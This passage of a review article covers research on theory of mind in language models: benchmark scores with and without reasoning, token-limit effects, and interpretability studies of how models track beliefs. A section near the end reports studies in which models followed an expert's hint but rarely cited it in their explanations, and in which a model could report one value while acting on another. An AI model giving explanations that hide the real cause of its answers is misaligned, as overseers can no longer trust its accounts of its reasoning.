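| Model | Five other changes (10 questions) | Transfer story, transparent containers | Transfer story, "on" for "in" |
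|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude, thinking off | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |

Claude did better with thinking on six questions and worse on none. This is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the questions come from only four stories. If thinking made no difference, the differences on all four stories would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Each improvement was also only half a point.

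In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. Claude's reasoning lists these events, calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It doesn't mention that a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view. (Claude returned a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, so it may have considered this and the summary left it out.)

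De Haan and colleagues suggest that people picture the scene, whereas a model has to work out from words that Adu can see the flower. They don't think the models were just repeating a familiar answer. Most of the models had no trouble with a see-through shoe box, but that story adds "so you can see what is inside". They could use what a character sees when the story stated it, but failed when they had to infer it, much like GPT-4 in Pi and colleagues' experiments. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has already classified the story as a classic test might not look for what is different about it.

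De Haan and colleagues did not report how people did on the new stories. Each of the two failed stories also says that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", so some readers might name the place where he expects the flower to be before he looks around. People failed half of the alterations that Strachan and colleagues gave them, so it is unclear how far a score of zero is below what people would score.

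### More false beliefs right, more true beliefs wrong

For broader evidence, de Haan and colleagues used benchmark scores for slightly older models, published in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. They emphasise FANToM, where OpenAI's o1-preview got 44% of the question groups completely right and DeepSeek R1 38%, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They take this as a sign that reasoning makes models more consistent. However, o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never got more than 2%.

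A reworded version of ToMi is more revealing, because it has separate scores for false-belief and true-belief questions.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
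| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its average score on ToMi stayed the same, but it came to answer nearly all the false-belief questions correctly and most of the true-belief ones incorrectly. It seems to have become more likely to give the false-belief answer whatever the character knew, so much of its apparent improvement on false beliefs may not reflect better reasoning. Errors in ToMi's answer key could explain some of the low scores, but not why they moved from false-belief to true-belief questions. More effort raised o1's true-belief score, so longer reasoning doesn't always cause this shift.

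The problem is smaller in newer models. In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with a step-by-step prompt correctly answered 98.5% of the true-belief questions and 99.5% of the false-belief questions from BigToM.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them new ways to reason about minds. They borrow this idea from research which found that reinforcement learning mostly helped models find answers that the original model could already produce. To test it on theory of mind, they suggest giving the original model many attempts at each question and counting how often at least one is right. The questions would need many possible answers, because random guesses would otherwise often succeed. Five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time when a question has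 two options, and 29% of the time when it has 15.

They acknowledge that their comparison can't settle the question, because Claude has still had reasoning training even when its thinking is switched off.

### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models. Their hardest benchmark, HiToM, uses template stories in which characters move an object between containers, leave the room one by one and sometimes deceive each other. Its questions cover beliefs up to the fourth order and have 15 answer options. ToMATO's questions are about conversations between role-playing language models and go up to second order. ToMBench covers desires, emotions and intentions as well as beliefs. Each cell below lists the non-reasoning model's score first and the reasoning model's score second.

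| Without and with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

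Reasoning raised every score on ToMBench and lowered every score on ToMATO, though some of the differences are tiny. On HiToM, it raised some scores and lowered others. The two Qwen3 rows are the fairest comparisons because each tests the same model with reasoning off and on, but one shows a gain on HiToM and the other a loss. On fourth-order questions, DeepSeek R1 scored 20% and V3 scored 61%.

Wrong answers on HiToM also tended to follow longer reasoning. Hard questions could cause both, so Gong and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed o3's effort setting. Its score on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, but effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Bawatneh and colleagues likewise found that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed characters' beliefs about equally well with thinking on and off, though they tested only 21 stories.

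Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning about minds, unlike mathematics, has few intermediate steps that a model can check, so long deliberation adds noise and can overturn a correct first answer. This may be true of a question about why somebody smiled, but it fits HiToM poorly, because anyone can check a HiToM answer by listing who was in the room at each point.

### Did the models run out of room?

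R1's errors on HiToM peak in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, possibly because the token limit cut those replies off. Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. English text averages roughly four or five characters per token, so a reply that hit the limit would be about that long.

A reply that reaches the limit in the middle of its reasoning has no final answer. If such replies counted as errors, the limit alone would make long reasoning look harmful, especially on the hardest questions. If the limit applied to o3, it could also have lowered o3's score at high effort without any fault in the reasoning. Gong and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendix how they scored unfinished replies or how many there were.

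One of their own experiments makes this explanation more likely. They stopped the Qwen3 models' reasoning at various lengths and made the models answer immediately. With a 1,500-token limit, Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. Qwen3-32B did best with a 2,000-token limit. If its replies could otherwise run to 2,048 tokens, that limit would hardly have shortened the reasoning and would mainly have guaranteed an answer.

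Another experiment cut off the model's reasoning when it was about to write "wait" for the third time, since the word often signals that a model is starting to recheck its work. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 from 57.1% to 70.1%. The cutoff could have helped by preventing second thoughts or simply by making the model finish.

Unfinished replies probably don't explain all the errors. Gong and colleagues read wrong answers and found mistakes in the reasoning, such as updating a character's belief after he had left the room. To find out how much the length limit matters, someone could rerun the test with a much higher one and report how many replies were still unfinished.

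### Working backwards from the options

A list of possible answers can also change how a model reasons. When Gong and colleagues removed the 15 options from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, so removing the options didn't simply make the questions easier. They conclude that the reasoning models had been searching the list for an answer they could justify instead of working through the story. In one of their examples, a model that jumps between options when given the list follows the events in order without it.

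The token limit complicates this result too. Checking 15 options takes up space, so without them more replies may have finished in time.

Gong and colleagues then had models reason before showing them the answer options. This helped on HiToM but not on the other benchmarks, where many questions have no single answer that can be worked out without the options. When asked why one girl smiled at another, a model guessed that the two were agreeing to go to the park, which wasn't among the options. The options help define questions like this, so a tester who removes them has to judge a wide range of reasonable replies.

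### Considering an answer and dropping it

The reasoning text sometimes includes the right answer even when the final reply does not. In one of de Haan and colleagues' Strange Stories, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour falls and bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" The reasoning text from both Claude and Grok-3-mini included sarcasm as a possible explanation, but both models answered that the father hadn't noticed the flour. A grader who saw only the final answers would not know that sarcasm had come up.

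*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. The researchers gave models a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. People usually infer this, although "some" is strictly compatible with "all". For each model, the researchers varied only the amount of reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens.

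Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading 37 percentage points more often with 128 tokens of thinking, but 28 points less often with no limit on thinking. GPT-5 gave the literal reading 21 points more often at its highest setting than at its lowest. Of 40 open-weight models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became less literal about "some".

More thinking can therefore change the belief a model attributes to a speaker, even with four times as much room to think as in Gong and colleagues' study. Neither reading is wrong, so this is a change of interpretation rather than a loss of ability. Thinking also made models better at understanding indirect answers, where the listener has to use the context. Its effect seems to depend on whether a question requires strict logic, everyday assumptions or careful tracking of the situation.

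### High scores with no reasoning to read

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, asked whether a model has to write out any reasoning to pass these tests. They trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on 3,200 questions, with no beliefs above third order. A model earned points for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places and for answering correctly, regardless of what it wrote as reasoning. They also trained copies of the models on the correct answers alone. The table shows accuracy on HiToM-style fourth-order questions.

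| Parameters | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 89% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 28% | 88% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 29% | 83% | 94% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 18% | 95% | 94% |

GPT-4o scored 46% on the same questions. As the models with up to 3 billion parameters improved, their reasoning became shorter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 88% shorter while its score on the original HiToM questions nearly doubled. In one example, the smallest model's reasoning consisted only of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions, but it then correctly answered a question about what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks.

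A model might do this by following a single rule. In many of these stories, the right answer for any order of belief is the object's location when the first of the named characters left the room. Ella left first, when the tomato was in the red envelope, so the answer is the red envelope. The rule works as well for four characters as for two, which could explain why training on third-order questions carried over to fourth-order ones. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the models used this rule. Their results show that a model can score high on these benchmarks without writing any reasoning about beliefs, but they don't show whether the models tracked beliefs internally.

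The models also did better on differently structured stories, though *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning does not give small models a theory of mind that generalises. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap between answers and reasoning. Small models trained to state an "if-then" rule before answering often left out the relevant character's perspective, even when their answers were right.

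The larger models kept writing usable reasoning. Lu and colleagues gave the long-context model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 92%. Accuracy was still 77% when they removed the concluding sentence, but the answer sometimes appears earlier in the reasoning too. In the example about Gracie, the model had already written three times that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope. GPT-4o-mini may therefore sometimes have copied the answer without following the argument.

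### Building one perspective at a time

Researchers can prescribe the steps a model follows when it reasons. *Think Twice* introduced a simple version, SimToM, in which a model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers from those alone. Lei and colleagues' RecToM extends this to nested beliefs. In the story where Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble to the box, for example, a question about nested beliefs is where Anne thinks Sally will look.

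1. The model turns each event into simple facts, such as "the marble is in the basket", and a program keeps a record of which facts hold after each event.
2. The model works out which parts of the record Anne could observe. Her version leaves out Sally's glance through the window. Where she saw nothing, her earlier beliefs carry over.
3. The model builds Sally's version from Anne's version, not from the full story. As far as Anne knows, Sally had gone before the marble moved, so in this version the marble is still in the basket.
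4. The model answers a plain question, "Where is the marble?", from the end of this last version.

If the model had built Sally's version from the full story, it would have answered "the box". Lei and colleagues compared RecToM with SimToM and ordinary step-by-step prompting on 400 HiToM questions.

| Model | Step by step | SimToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
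| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 90.5% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 76.0% | 83.8% | 99.5% |

RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per question with GPT-5.4, 11 times as many as step-by-step prompting, so generating a lot of text doesn't by itself make answers worse. GPT-5.4 scored 100% at every effort setting, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 97.3% to 98.5% as the setting was raised.

The method also makes part of the reasoning easier to trust. In the last step, the model receives the question and the final version of events but not the story, so it has to answer from that version or guess. With an ordinary chain of thought, a tester has to plant cues or cut the reasoning short to learn whether the answer depended on it. RecToM's earlier steps are less transparent, because a reader can't see how the model judges what each character could observe. Some of its mistakes came from these judgments. In one BigToM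 story, it judged that Leonardo had seen a falling branch, although the text said he hadn't noticed it.

A perfect score with RecToM is weaker evidence of a model's own ability than a perfect score without it, because Lei and colleagues supplied the plan for nesting one perspective inside another. They also supplied rules about who can observe what, such as that everyone notices when somebody leaves a room, and they acknowledge that such rules may not be available in less controlled settings. On FANToM's conversations, where it is harder to tell who heard what, RecToM's scores ranged from 86% to 98%.

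Higher-order questions remain difficult for newer models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 on 1,800 questions, with no extended thinking in the main runs. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. SimToM, which has the model take a character's perspective, barely changed the GPT and Claude scores and lowered Gemini's to 40.8%. With another method, HopTrace, all four models scored between 70% and 73%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly outscored GPT-6 Sol.

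## Examining how models compute beliefs internally

A model can also answer a false-belief question with a single word and no written reasoning. To find out how it arrives at that word, researchers record the model's internal activity and then alter that activity. They need open-weight models for this, so the results below come from models weaker than the leading commercial ones.

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these numbers, called activations, one layer at a time, and the final activations for the last token determine what the model writes next. Attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, move information between tokens. While processing a token, a head gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, and takes information mainly from those with the highest weights. At the end of "Sally will look in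 the", for example, a head might give most of its weight to the earlier word "basket".

In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations, for example, whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it when it answers.

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and measuring the effect on its answer. In a made-up example using two versions of the Sally-Anne story, the model's log odds for "basket" over "box" are 4 when Sally is out of the room and −3 when she watches the move. The researcher records one attention head's output at the last token of the first version, then reruns the second version with that output in place of the head's own, leaving the rest of the model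 to run as usual. If the log odds rise from −3 to −1, the head's output has shifted them by 2 towards "basket". Repeating this for every head, over many pairs of stories, shows which heads affect the answer.

### Finding Noor's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on BigToM's stories, including the one about Noor and the oat milk. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the story's character would believe it.

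Many attention heads encoded the facts. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. A head could not reach that accuracy just by detecting the words "does not see", because Noor would accept one of the two statements that follow those words and reject the other.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads towards the pattern for "true for Noor, false in fact" while the model answered questions about beliefs. The last column shows how often a model got both versions of a story right.

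| Model | False belief | True belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Pushes in random directions changed no score by more than three points, so the direction mattered. Mistral got better at telling the two versions apart, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek scored 74% and 63% on the two versions, which means it must have got both right in at least 37% of stories, and the actual figure was 38%. In nearly all the other stories it got exactly one version right, so the push mostly made it favour the false-belief answer.

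*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that internal representations of beliefs become more reliable in larger models and with instruction training. But representations of other people's beliefs still shift with irrelevant changes in wording, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

### Looking back for the answer

Zhu and colleagues showed that belief information affects the model's answers, but they did not show how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

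1. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. Alongside its representation of "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup, both "second".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the matching entry, which gives it "second drink".
4. It looks back for the second drink and retrieves "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They copied activations from the end of that prompt into the end of the original one. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this answer because the copied activations at that stage mean "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Copying after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved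 the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that say whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can't see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. The researchers replaced the activations for the sentence about who can see whom with those from a story in which Bob can see her. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, as long as they made the swap between about layers 10 and 23. By later layers, the model had already passed the information on to other tokens.

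The evidence for these steps is strong, but the stories are easy. Nobody moves or replaces anything, so the characters may lack information but don't hold false beliefs, though Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM. The stories also state who can see what, so the model doesn't have to infer it, as GPT-4 struggled to do in the stories about transparent containers.

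### Blue for Anna, red in reality

A model also has to keep a character's belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used models from three families, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and trained a search procedure to find the small part of the activations that controls the answer.

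The researchers found two such parts. The first, which they call a value slot, stores the colour. Swapping the part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, 87% to 95% as effectively, so the slot does not separate belief from fact. The second, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects which colour to retrieve. To show that the router does not carry a colour itself, the researchers copied it from a text about a different object in a different colour. For example, when they copied it from a text about a green object, the answer about the cup switched from red to blue, never to green.

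Removing the router from OLMo 2 lowered its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This shows that the model relies on the router in ordinary use. Without it, the model tended to give the colour from the other perspective.

One result also shows why probing isn't enough. In a Qwen model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour was part of Anna's belief or of reality. Yet the part of the activations at that word that controlled the answer worked almost equally well for belief and reality. Someone with only the probe result could easily have concluded that the model separates the two there.

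Most of these texts state the belief outright, so a model can answer without inferring anything about Anna's mind. In another test, Carol sees one of two people paint the cup, and the model has to infer what colour she thinks it is. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases. But Steele and colleagues changed the text here, not the activations, so they don't know where in the model this inference happens.

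### From a food truck to a Python list

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether any of the mechanisms that models use to compute beliefs are used only for beliefs. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers.

The two versions in the Sally-Anne swap described earlier differ in both the right answer and whether Sally's belief is true, so an influential head might carry information about either. Sahin and colleagues separated the two. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane, so she will look for it on Elm Avenue. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. The answer is still Elm Avenue, but now her belief is true.

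If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first story to the second should change nothing. If it carries the mismatch between Alice's belief and the world, the model's answer should shift towards the truck's old location, which in the second story is Juniper Lane. To find heads that carry the answer, the researchers instead kept the mismatch the same and swapped the street names.

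The heads that tracked the mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads belonged to both groups. When a pair of stories differed in both mismatch and answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. Either separate effect alone had a correlation of 0.81 or less with the combined effect. This suggests that the model combines two fairly separate steps.

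Sahin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. The other uses a few lines of Python. If a program sets `b = a.copy()` and then changes list `a`, list `b` keeps the old value, like Alice's outdated belief. If it sets `b = a` instead, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

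The heads that tracked the mismatch were largely the same in all three tasks. The patterns of effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. The researchers then took 22 heads that tracked mismatches in the belief stories and calculated how their outputs differed between matching and mismatching cases in each task. They applied each task's difference to questions from all three tasks. The table shows how much this shifted the model's preference between the two answers, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own difference.

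| Questions about | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph signal worked at least as well as the belief signal on questions about beliefs, even though the researchers calculated and tested the belief signal on the same prompts, which should have favoured it. But the lower rows show that the tasks share only some of their mechanisms. When the researchers shuffled the signals among the 22 heads, the effect almost disappeared.

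In all the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location comes first in the text, so the "mismatch" heads could simply have been selecting the first location. With the answer's position held fixed in the Python programs, the heads still kept roughly 90% or more of their effect. This is good evidence against the simpler explanation, though it comes only from code.

### Moving attention without changing many answers

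Sahin and colleagues think the mismatch signal directs the later heads' attention. To test this, they added or subtracted the average activation difference between false-belief and true-belief stories just before layer 42. Without this change, the retrieval heads put 11.5% of their attention on the old location and 3.5% on the current one in false-belief stories. Subtracting the difference reversed this pattern, and adding it to true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

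The model's answers changed less often. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64% when the researchers added the signal to true-belief stories. When they subtracted it from false-belief stories, accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as with a random change of the same size. Adding and subtracting the signal both reduced the model's preference for the right answer, but subtracting it rarely reversed that preference.

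Restoring what the retrieval heads searched for undid 58% of the change in preference on true-belief stories and 21% on false-belief ones. The signal therefore works partly by directing these heads, but much of its effect must arise in other ways. Because the stories have only two locations, it is also hard to tell whether the signal identifies a location or just biases the heads towards one.

The basic pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. Mismatch heads again came before answer heads, the two effects were again additive (correlation 0.99), and many of the same heads tracked mismatches in both beliefs and photographs. The researchers did not repeat the steering or attention-shift experiments on this model.

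Sahin and colleagues used only three story outlines, all about first-order beliefs. They leave open whether the same heads handle second-order beliefs, desires, intentions or a belief that changes several times. They also don't know when in training the heads develop. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia models whose influence grows during pretraining, but it has not shown that these serve the same function as the heads Sahin and colleagues studied.

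### Whether a shared mechanism counts against theory of mind

Psychologists compare false beliefs with outdated photographs for a similar reason. Deborah Zaitchik designed the photograph task for children in 1990, and brain researchers later adopted it as a control. *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy* explains that both kinds of story describe an outdated representation and make similar demands, but only the belief stories involve a mind. Brain scans consistently show more activity in the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex for the belief stories. Researchers usually take this as evidence that people have some machinery specialised for thinking about minds.

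People presumably use some of the same processes for both tasks, such as remembering where the truck was, so the human studies set aside whatever the tasks share and look at what is left. Finding shared processes in a model therefore doesn't show that it differs from people. The model would differ if nothing specific to beliefs remained once the shared processes were set aside, and Sahin and colleagues say they have not shown this.

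The results hint that some heads may be specific to beliefs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a significant effect on the mismatch in belief stories, compared with 19 in photograph stories, so at least 30 passed the test only for beliefs. However, the threshold was higher for photographs, which may explain some or all of these heads.

The method could also have missed a belief-specific step, because the researchers swapped the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt. By then, a model may already have inferred that Alice did not see the truck move. Prakash and colleagues found information about who could see whom much earlier, in the sentence that states it. Inferring from "drives past the food truck" that Alice will miss what happens next requires knowledge about people that has no obvious equivalent in Python. A model could make that inference with a specialised mechanism, then pass the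 result to a general mechanism for outdated information.

The photograph is also an imperfect match for a false belief. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall. Her belief about where the van is now is wrong, whereas an old photograph of the van by the lake would still accurately record where it was. A mechanism that only detects a difference between two records could handle both cases without representing Julia's belief as a mistake about the present.

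*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion to the study of blue and red cups, supports the general reading. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that a router trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also largely controlled answers about beliefs and the past. Beliefs were no more separate from the other contexts than those contexts were from each other, though routers trained on paintings transferred less well. Here too, the texts mostly state what somebody believes, so the result is more about how a model stores and selects a belief than how it infers one.

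These findings count against the idea that the models only recite the ending of a familiar plot, since recitation would not explain why a signal from Python code shifts answers about Alice. They also weaken the case for treating a pass on the classic stories as evidence of theory of mind. Quesque and Rossetti require that no simpler process can explain success, and a general process for tracking outdated information may be enough for stories this simple. Whether the models also have something that deserves to be called theory of mind depends largely on how they infer what a character knows. None of these experiments has located that inference in stories that leave the character's knowledge unstated.

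### Comparing the explanation with the mechanism

Internal evidence could also help test explanations. Suppose a model answers "Elm Avenue" and explains that Alice didn't see Bob move the truck. A researcher could replace the activations that represent what Alice saw with those from a story in which she watched him move it. If the answer changes to Juniper Lane, the explanation cites a factor that does affect the answer. If the answer stays the same, the replaced activations did not determine it, although the same information might have affected it through other activations.

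This would not show that the model drew on the cause of its answer when explaining it, since the model could have inferred a good reason from the story. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested for a connection between cause and explanation with multiple-choice questions. Adding a sentence that said an expert favoured a wrong option made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. Of the four models tested for explanations, three attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations. A model might still have used the expert's opinion internally while writing an explanation that never mentioned it.

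Most of the internal evidence failed its controls. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an activity pattern that identified the option the expert had named, and altering this pattern strongly affected the explanation stage. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Comparing the first pattern only with a random one would have made the result look convincing. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the changes differed in size, so that result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the connection is not established, because it could run through parts of the model that the experiments did not touch.

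Training may create such a connection. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after models had learned to explain their own behaviour, changing their activations moved their answers and explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89). That study did not use belief tasks either.

The companion study by Steele and colleagues comes closer, because it separates what a model reports from what it uses. The model read a colour and a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In a small Qwen model, changing one part of the activations always changed the colour it reported but never the recipient it named. A different part controlled the recipient. In a Falcon model, changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. A model can therefore report one value while acting on another, at least after a researcher has changed its activations.

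No published study appears to have checked explanations of false-belief answers against the internal causes of those answers. The attention heads studied by Sahin and colleagues would be a good place to start. A researcher could alter the mismatch signal while the model explains a fixed answer, and see whether the model becomes less likely to write that Alice missed the move. Scrambled signals would serve as one control. The photograph stories would serve as another, because a model explaining its answer faithfully should mention when someone took the picture but not what anyone believes.

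## How researchers' readings of the results changed, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues reported in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) that GPT-3 lacked theory of mind. They tested it on ToMi's Sally-Anne stories and on SocialIQA, a set of three-option questions about everyday social situations. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 55% on SocialIQA, over 30 points below people. On ToMi, it got 90% to 100% of the factual questions right but at most 60% of the two-option belief questions.

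GPT-3 often mixed up the people in a story. In one SocialIQA question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the model is asked what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracy will save up for a vacation, which is more likely to be Aubrey's plan. On ToMi, GPT-3 tended to name the object's latest location, while some later models, such as o3-mini, tended to name its old location.

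Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that making models bigger would be enough. They suggested training models through interaction, or building in assumptions about people. But they cited a SocialIQA score of 73% for Google's PaLM, a larger model, so their evidence against scale was mixed.

### One paper's changing scores

Four months later, Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested newer versions of GPT-3 and reached a very different conclusion. He suggested that an ability like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training, because stories are full of people with differing beliefs and a model that tracked those beliefs would be better at predicting the next word. He told Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, that he had shelved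 the project after early GPT models did badly. When he tried again in January 2023, he said, "suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right".

The two papers reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. ToMi includes true-belief questions, but the first version of Kosinski's paper had no true-belief controls. By November 2024 he had revised the paper six times, changing the stories, the scoring and the title. The table shows how the scores changed (a dash means he gave no figure).

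| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | Revised stories, no controls | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 70% | 70% | – | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 93% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | – | 95% | – | 75% |

Davinci-003 was the same model throughout, so its fall from 90% to 20% came from changes to the test. Kosinski attributes 30 points to the revised stories and 40 to the controls. At least one revision removed a hint. The original story about John's cat said that John didn't know what had happened in the room while he was away, and the revised version says only that he comes home and wants to play with the cat.

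The comparison with children changed even more. In February 2023, Kosinski reported that davinci-003 performed at the level of nine-year-olds. In the March version of the paper, the model scored slightly lower and matched seven-year-olds, and in the final version it performed below the average three-year-old. Kosinski took the children's scores in the February and final versions from different research, so the model's "age" depended on which children's scores he used as well as on the stories.

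Measuring how much the models themselves improved requires comparing them on the same test. In the last column, GPT-4 scored 55 points higher than davinci-003. Changes in the stories or scoring can't explain that gap, although training on similar puzzles could explain part of it.

In February 2024, Kosinski gave the paper a plainer title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The first version said the results suggested that recent models had theory of mind. The final version leaves that question to the reader, although its abstract still mentions the "intriguing possibility" that theory of mind emerged spontaneously.

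The old numbers are still cited despite the revisions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), for example, reports that davinci-003 scored 93% and performed as well as nine-year-olds.

### Kosinski's case for theory of mind

In the later version of the paper, Kosinski considers three explanations for the models' success: they recalled the endings of similar stories, they got the answers by luck or from superficial patterns in the wording, or they tracked what the characters believed. He accepts that the first two probably explain some of the answers.

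He argues that recall can't explain most of them, because the stories were new and a model that repeated a remembered ending would get the controls wrong. A model would need something like theory of mind to adapt the ending correctly. He also doesn't count some exposure to such stories as an objection, since children too seem to learn about minds partly from stories and conversations about people who think differently.

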